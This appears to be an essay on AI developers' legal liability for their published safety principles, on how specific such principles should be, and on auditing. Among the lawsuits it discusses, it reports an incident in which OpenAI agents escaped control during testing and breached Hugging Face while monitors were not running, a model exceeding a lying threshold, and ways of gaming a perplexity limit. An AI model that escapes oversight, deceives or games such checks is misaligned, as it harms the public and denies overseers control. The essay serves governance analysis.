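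### A vague AI clause and a precise one

OpenAI's commitment to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all would almost certainly count as puffery. It expresses a purpose, and no test could show it to be false. A claimant could have a stronger case only with evidence that OpenAI had privately rejected that purpose when it published the commitment.

xAI's framework of August 2025 is different, because it set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, and the coding model that xAI released a week later exceeded it. A customer or a state could argue that the framework, which was still online, misdescribed how xAI decided what to release. The number makes that claim "objectively verifiable" in the Ninth Circuit's sense.

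The claim could still fail. xAI would repeat its defence that the limit didn't apply to coding models, and the claimant would have to show that the limit mattered to customers. It plausibly mattered to programmers, who lose time if a model misreports what its code does, but few of them may have read the framework.

The SEC complaint about Google's help with drone footage is in a similar position. The phrase "We will not design or deploy" in Google's principles is firmer than the wording of most ethics codes, but it would be hard to show that an account spending less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month mattered to Google's investors.

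### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, misled consumers about its safety and failed to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values.

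The states also say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports. This allegation comes closest to a claim about published principles, and "adequate" is as hard to apply here as in a safety framework. The states would have a stronger case if they relied on specific statements about which tests OpenAI ran. Their allegation about undisclosed risks is less vulnerable to the puffery defence, because it depends more on what OpenAI knew and left out. Other allegations don't require a misleading statement. Iowa, for example, accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026).

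*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". A court would probably regard "industry-leading" as puffery if somebody sued over it. OpenAI also mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and anyone can check whether those exist.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. Among other things, it wants a court to stop the company from continuing to "misrepresent ChatGPT as safe", in the words of EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Whether "safe" is a factual claim depends on context. In a slogan it may mean very little, but a parent who reads that a product is safe for children could reasonably infer that the company has no serious evidence to the contrary.

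### California's case about monitoring and sandboxes

California sued on 16 November over the breach of Hugging Face, calling it "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state relies more directly than the other eight on what OpenAI told the public about its own safeguards. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that:

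- OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight
- it described its safeguards as including robust monitoring and sandboxes (closed test environments) strong enough to keep models from breaking out
- these statements were misleading, because OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient
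- OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing

The allegation about constant oversight may be the strongest of these. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the tests involved, so an unqualified public statement that they always ran would have been false. But "strict control" and "constant oversight" are California's summary, and a judge would look at OpenAI's own words. If OpenAI said only that it took monitoring seriously, its position would be much like Cigna's.

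The internal policies could also help California prove that a public statement by OpenAI was misleading, for example if the company told people that it had effective safeguards while its staff were ignoring the rules behind them. Breaking an internal rule doesn't by itself deceive the public, because the public has never seen the rule.

OpenAI could also argue that people don't choose a chatbot because of how its developer runs experiments. That argument is reasonable for someone who wants help with an email, but weaker for a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its computers. The complaint's cover lists the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, not SB 53, and the nuisance claim doesn't require a misleading statement.

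### A lawsuit that relies on the companies' warnings

The same month, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The groups are asking a San Francisco court for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July escape of OpenAI's agents and other cases in which AI models acted without human control. It then cites the companies' statements about danger rather than their commitments. Examples include Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiff groups treat these statements as admissions, alleging that the companies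 know they have no reliable way to control their systems and are building more powerful ones anyway.

That argument avoids the puffery defence, because the groups don't claim that the warnings deceived anyone. It also doesn't test whether a published principle is binding, since a company can't break a warning. At most, warnings help show that a company foresaw a harm. Published commitments could add support by showing which precautions the companies considered necessary.

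The groups must first show they are entitled to sue. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that staff time an organisation diverts to counter an unfair practice can count as lost money or property.

### How a prospectus changes the position

A safety policy on a website carries much more legal risk once the company describes it in a prospectus. The prospectus is the main part of the registration statement that a company must file with the SEC to sell shares to the public in the United States. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy those shares can sue the company if the registration statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show that they relied on the statement.

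Anthropic's filing is an example. The company first told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI progress, and on 10 November it told them that it had done so.

A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on roughly that basis, over warnings about security problems that the company allegedly knew about. Anthropic's first wording carried a similar risk, because METR had found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early warning threshold. But Anthropic replaced the wording within days, and Section 11 applies to the text in force when the registration takes effect.

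The second wording is partly an opinion, since Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if it doesn't sincerely hold that opinion, or if the opinion is misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. A hedge such as "we believe" therefore protects a company less in a prospectus than it protected Google in its AI Principles.

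Anthropic's plans for this threshold include logging all critical AI development. If a prospectus described this logging as already in place when it wasn't, buyers could point to a false statement of fact. Their case would be much weaker if the prospectus described only a logging policy, which the company could change.

Investor law exists to compensate shareholders, so it protects the public only where a safety failure would also matter to the share price. It does encourage companies to disclose risks. According to the four groups' complaint, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could have faced investor claims for leaving out such a risk, but within days the groups used the disclosure as evidence in their lawsuit against the company.

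### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court for breach of a "Founding Agreement". No signed contract had that name. Musk assembled the agreement from emails with the other founders and from OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which stated that the organisation's technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI would seek to make technology open source "when applicable". He dropped that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

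In the federal case Musk relied more on charitable trust law. He argued that he had donated for a charitable purpose recorded in the founding documents and emails, and that OpenAI had then used the assets to build a commercial business. This avoids one difficulty with contract law, because donors don't need to receive anything in exchange. But they do need to show that they gave for a sufficiently definite purpose, and OpenAI denied that it had ever promised Musk to remain a nonprofit. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, and indicated that whether a trust or contract existed could be decided either way.

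At the trial in spring 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, Not For Private Gain reports. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted that finding.

OpenAI therefore won without a ruling that its founding documents were merely aspirations. Another donor could still make the same argument about a more recent gift. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charitable trust claim, though he is unlikely to challenge a restructuring he agreed not to oppose.

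### Does liability make principles vaguer?

Cigna won because its statements were generic and cautious, whereas JinkoSolar's detailed, confident statements got it into legal trouble. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2019) wrote that the Cigna court had "effectively offered companies guidance" on how to describe their compliance policies. A company that follows this guidance would publish principles too generic to judge its conduct by.

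OpenAI's two frameworks are some evidence that this is happening. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework provides for work with third parties on evaluations and safeguard testing. The document OpenAI published for legal purposes says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input", as Not For Private Gain points out.

But companies write vaguely for other reasons too. Most of the Asilomar principles were impossible to check in 2017, when hardly anyone expected a lawsuit over them. Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause before SB 53 existed, and it has cited competition and the difficulty of measuring risk as reasons for its later changes.

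Vague wording also protects companies less reliably than the Cigna decision suggests. Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* argues that the decision is "far from the decisive victory" that defence lawyers describe. Pomerantz represents investors, so it has an interest in that view, but Signet's settlement supports the argument. Vagueness also has a commercial cost, since a bank or hospital deciding whether to use an AI agent will probably want to know how the developer monitors it.

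The objection is stronger for promises about the future, which a company can't be sure of keeping, than for reports on what it has already done. The statement "We ran these tests on 3 March, and the model failed two of them" is as specific as anything in JinkoSolar's prospectus. If it is true and leaves out nothing important, an investor or an attorney general would have little basis for calling it deceptive.

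## Would more specific principles be better?

More specific principles would make violations easier to judge if someone can get the evidence, but a more precise clause usually covers fewer cases and attracts fewer signatories. Critics are right that general wording can hide disagreement, but medicine manages with equally general principles because it has institutions that apply them. The most promising design is probably a general aim combined with a few exact duties and an independent body that can rule on cases those duties don't cover.

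### The case against vague principles

Mittelstadt noted that many AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. He thought the resemblance misleading, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

- a common aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history that has produced detailed norms of good conduct
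- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- legal and professional accountability, such as malpractice law and the loss of a licence

Without more specific principles, people can agree on a word but disagree on what it requires. For example, two banks could promise that their AI will lend "fairly". One might mean approving the same share of applicants from every ethnic group, and the other applying the same credit criteria to everyone. If the groups' credit records differ, a lending model usually can't do both, but the banks can sign the same promise without noticing that they disagree. Signing has no downside for them, as Mittelstadt points out, and may improve their reputations.

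Hagendorff adds that general principles encourage people to pass responsibility on to others. He also cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Only some of the participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to their answers on any dilemma.

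The experiment compared a code with no code, not a general code with a specific one, so it is weaker evidence against vagueness than it may seem. Perhaps no document changes much unless somebody enforces it. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations had made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. *Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021), a review of 27 studies, found that vague principles were among the main reported obstacles to adopting AI ethics, but it collected researchers' opinions about obstacles and didn't measure their effects.

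Medicine also suggests that vagueness alone is not the problem, since "avoid harm" is no more specific than most of the Asilomar principles. According to Mittelstadt, doctors rarely apply such principles directly. They follow hospital policies and precedents from similar cases, and ethics committees and professional boards deal with hard cases. The principles can stay general because other people work out what they require in practice.

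### What has changed since 2019

Accountability has changed the most. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and several states have sued OpenAI. Methods have improved too, at least for catastrophic risks, where developers have thresholds and tests that didn't exist in 2019, but nobody has made comparable progress on the principle of "dignity".

AI developers still have nothing quite like a doctor's duty to a patient. OpenAI's agreement with California comes closest, because it requires directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues. But that mission is to benefit all of humanity, and there is no equivalent of a medical board where people can complain. Mittelstadt suggested licensing AI developers, starting with those who work on high-risk systems, but there is no general licensing yet, so an engineer whom one company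 dismisses for ignoring safety rules can work for another.

AI development may in time acquire some of the professional history it lacks. Mittelstadt notes that medicine often revised its standards after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The breach of Hugging Face was far less serious, but it has already contributed to an accord and a lawsuit.

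### The case for general wording

#### People who disagree can sign

Companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to have an independent auditor and argue later about what the auditor should examine. If they had to settle everything first, they might never reach an agreement.

A compromise on vague wording isn't real agreement, as Mittelstadt would point out, but it can lead to some. The White House accord had no deadlines at first but gained some about two months later, and a government task force met the companies to follow up. By contrast, most of the key terms in the Asilomar principles are as undefined as they were in 2017. Vague wording is easier to defend as a first step if someone is responsible for making it more specific.

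#### The text survives technical change

The proposal to limit AI development by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a good test of this argument. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures to support it. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when a model predicts better. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data.

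*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). So a limit on how low a model's loss could go, set just below o3's, would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Asilomar principle 22 doesn't have this problem, because "rapidly increasing quality" covers improvements from any technique.

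Principle 22 has not become outdated, partly because it is too vague for anyone to say exactly when it applies. Drafters can instead set a numerical limit and update it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover support a perplexity limit, despite its flaws, as a baseline that developers could amend repeatedly. But companies might amend the limit whenever it became inconvenient, so they shouldn't be able to change it alone.

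#### General clauses reach conduct that nobody foresaw

The phrase "corner-cutting on safety standards" in Asilomar principle 5 arguably covers OpenAI's failure to run software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. If the Asilomar attendees had listed specific safety measures instead, they would probably not have included such monitors, and the principle would not have covered the failure.

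General clauses have the advantage of covering unforeseen conduct, but they do so effectively only if somebody has the authority to apply them. Critics can cite principle 5 against OpenAI, but they can't show that any signatory broke it.

#### Precise rules invite compliance with the letter alone

Larsen and colleagues give a striking example of how a developer could cheat on a perplexity limit. To calculate perplexity, one takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each piece of a text before seeing it, and then averages the logarithms over all *n* pieces:

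perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If the model gives even one piece of the test text a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite. A company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. A single word like "zebra" in the test text would then give the model an infinitely bad score, so it would never reach the limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler ones exist, and that it may be unclear whether some changes to training count as tricks.

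Companies could also get different scores without cheating. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens (pieces of text) per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.625. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss per token between about 0.68 and 0.7, so the first model wouldn't have reached that range and the second would have passed it, although they are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

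Vague promises are no harder to evade than precise ones. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a promise to write a "viable safety case" (an argument that a system is safe enough). Mittelstadt reports that people often follow the letter of professional codes rather than the spirit, and many of those codes are quite general. Google could defend its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the White House commitments had no deadline. When a precise rule is evaded, its drafters can at least see more easily how it happened and close the loophole.

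#### Only those who promise precisely can be caught

The most serious objection to specific principles, at least while they are voluntary, is that they expose careful companies to accusations that vaguer competitors avoid. In 2024, Anthropic finished its evaluations three days later than the three months it had promised. If it had set no limit, it couldn't have been late. This problem gets worse as enforcement improves.

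Graders can offset some of the disadvantage of precise promises by giving credit for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, 90% for external audits because it had committed to annual ones. Microsoft got 10% because it only acknowledged the value of external review. But a good grade does little to offset the risk of a lawsuit. A better answer is a minimum that applies to every company regardless of what it promises, such as California's requirement to publish a report by the day a frontier model is deployed.

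### Two Asilomar principles, rewritten

The following versions of principles 5 and 22 are illustrations, not anyone's proposal. Each has five sentences, which cover in order whom the clause binds, what it requires, when, what evidence would show a breach, and who decides. "The board" is an independent body whose members the companies pay for but don't choose.

#### Principle 5: corner-cutting

> This clause binds every company that signs it and develops frontier models. The companies must agree on a list of safety tests by 1 March 2027, and each must complete all of them before releasing a frontier model. A model counts as released when anyone outside the company can use it. Each company must keep dated records of its tests and show them to the board. The board decides whether a company has broken this clause and publishes its decision within 30 days of the release.

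If a more specific principle only required a company to complete a test, the company could obey it by spending one afternoon on a test that used to take a month. Its records would show that it had completed the test, even though it had cut the kind of corner that the original principle is about.

One more sentence would mostly prevent this: "A company may not spend less staff time or computing power on a test than it did for its previous frontier model, unless the board agrees in advance." This adds a standard that the original lacks, the company's own past conduct.

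The new clause is much narrower than the old one. It covers only tests before release, so OpenAI could have complied with it while running internal experiments without monitors. It also excludes most of the people who signed the Asilomar principles, because they don't run companies. The clause would also put off the companies that had tested most thoroughly, because they would have to meet the highest standard. Any company planning to sign would have a reason to test less thoroughly on the last model it released before signing.

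#### Principle 22: recursive self-improvement

> This clause binds every company that signs it and uses AI to develop AI. The company must let the board test its best model every three months. The trigger is a year in which the company's best model, released or not, improves on those tests at least twice as fast as its best model did in 2024. Within 30 days of the trigger, the company must start logging everything its AI agents do in developing models. After the trigger, it may not train a more capable model until the board confirms that the logging works. The board decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the company has complied.

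Here a company could have its AI agents search for better training methods without using them in any model. Its best model would hardly improve, so it would not reach the trigger. The company could then train one model with everything it had found and make several years' progress at once, before any required safeguards were in place. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang and raise the same problem for perplexity limits. They add that other developers could obtain the methods through leaks or theft.

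A second trigger would repair the clause: "The clause also applies if the company's methods, whether used or not, make training nine times as efficient within a year." In Anthropic's example of normal progress, a ninefold gain would take two years.

To check this, the board would have to see the company's unpublished methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic might accept that, since it has already let METR see evidence of this kind, but a company that has never given outsiders such access probably wouldn't. The rewrite also drops self-replication entirely and reduces "strict safety and control measures" to logging. Even after the repair, a company would still comply if it logged everything but nobody read the logs.

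### Mixed designs

Drafters could keep the original principle 5 as a general aim and add the rewritten clause as a minimum. A skipped test would then be a clear breach. Whether running experiments without monitors is a breach would remain open to argument, but the text would at least cover it. The text must also state that meeting the minimum doesn't prove that a company has met the aim, because otherwise companies will treat the minimum as the whole duty.

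A text can also let companies depart from a rule if they explain why. Listed companies in Britain have followed their corporate governance code on this basis since the 1990s. Companies may be more willing to sign such a text because they keep some freedom, and departing from a rule without explanation becomes a breach. Google would have had to explain the missing report on the day it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weakness is that a company can give an empty explanation. Drafters can require the company to state the rule, the reason, the expected duration and any substitute safeguard, but somebody still has to judge whether the reason is good.

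That is an argument for naming an independent body, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they assigned an expert panel to verify AGI. A clause could then require only "adequate" safeguards. The body's early decisions would serve as precedents, gradually making the clause more specific without anyone having to foresee every case. Mittelstadt similarly recommended case studies of real AI systems to specify principles and set precedents.

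The perplexity debate also points towards such a body. Larsen and colleagues support a limit provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and note that Pachocki didn't name one. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wants developers to track loss, models' capabilities after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. No obvious formula combines these measures, so someone would have to use judgement if a model became slightly more capable but much better at evading its monitors.

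The drawback is that companies would give up control without knowing how the body would rule, and with good reason to worry about its competence. The public would also have good reason to worry about whether the body was independent.

### Auditing a company against its own principles

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, made an early proposal for applying general principles. Their 2020 paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describes how a company's own staff could audit a product against the company's AI principles before launch. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection.

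In one of their examples, an invented consultancy considers building a tool to screen for child abuse. One of its five principles is safety and avoiding harm. In the scoping stage, the auditors confirm which principles apply and ask whom the tool could affect. In the mapping stage, they start listing ways it could fail. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger. This turns "avoid harm" into a list of specific failures to look for. The auditors then collect records of the data and design, and use these to decide what to test. The results can lead the company to abandon the product.

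The method can also find problems in products that seem harmless. The consultancy's other client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The auditors realise that it may not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions, which can turn an audit into box-ticking. They suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. This is good advice for auditors who can ask follow-up questions, but outsiders who compare many companies often need yes-or-no answers, as in the scoring of the White House commitments.

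Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, which outside auditors at the time usually couldn't. But they work for the company they are judging and report mainly to their colleagues. More recent proposals therefore try to give outsiders similar access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and recommends that outsiders check. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Anthropic's commitment covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had assessed a risk on time without judging whether the assessment was any good.

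*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent proposal, goes further. It proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would look at the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. Their findings would lapse when key assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a major change to a model.

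The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2 they see more confidential information and depend less on the company's word. At level 4 they could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

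Access to a model alone probably won't be enough. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a paper from May 2026, makes this point in its title. To check compliance with the rewritten principle 22, for example, an auditor would need the company's research records, because no test of its best model could reveal training methods that the company had found but not used.

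Auditors can also be lenient with companies that might hire them again. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

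A company that signed the White House accord could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show.
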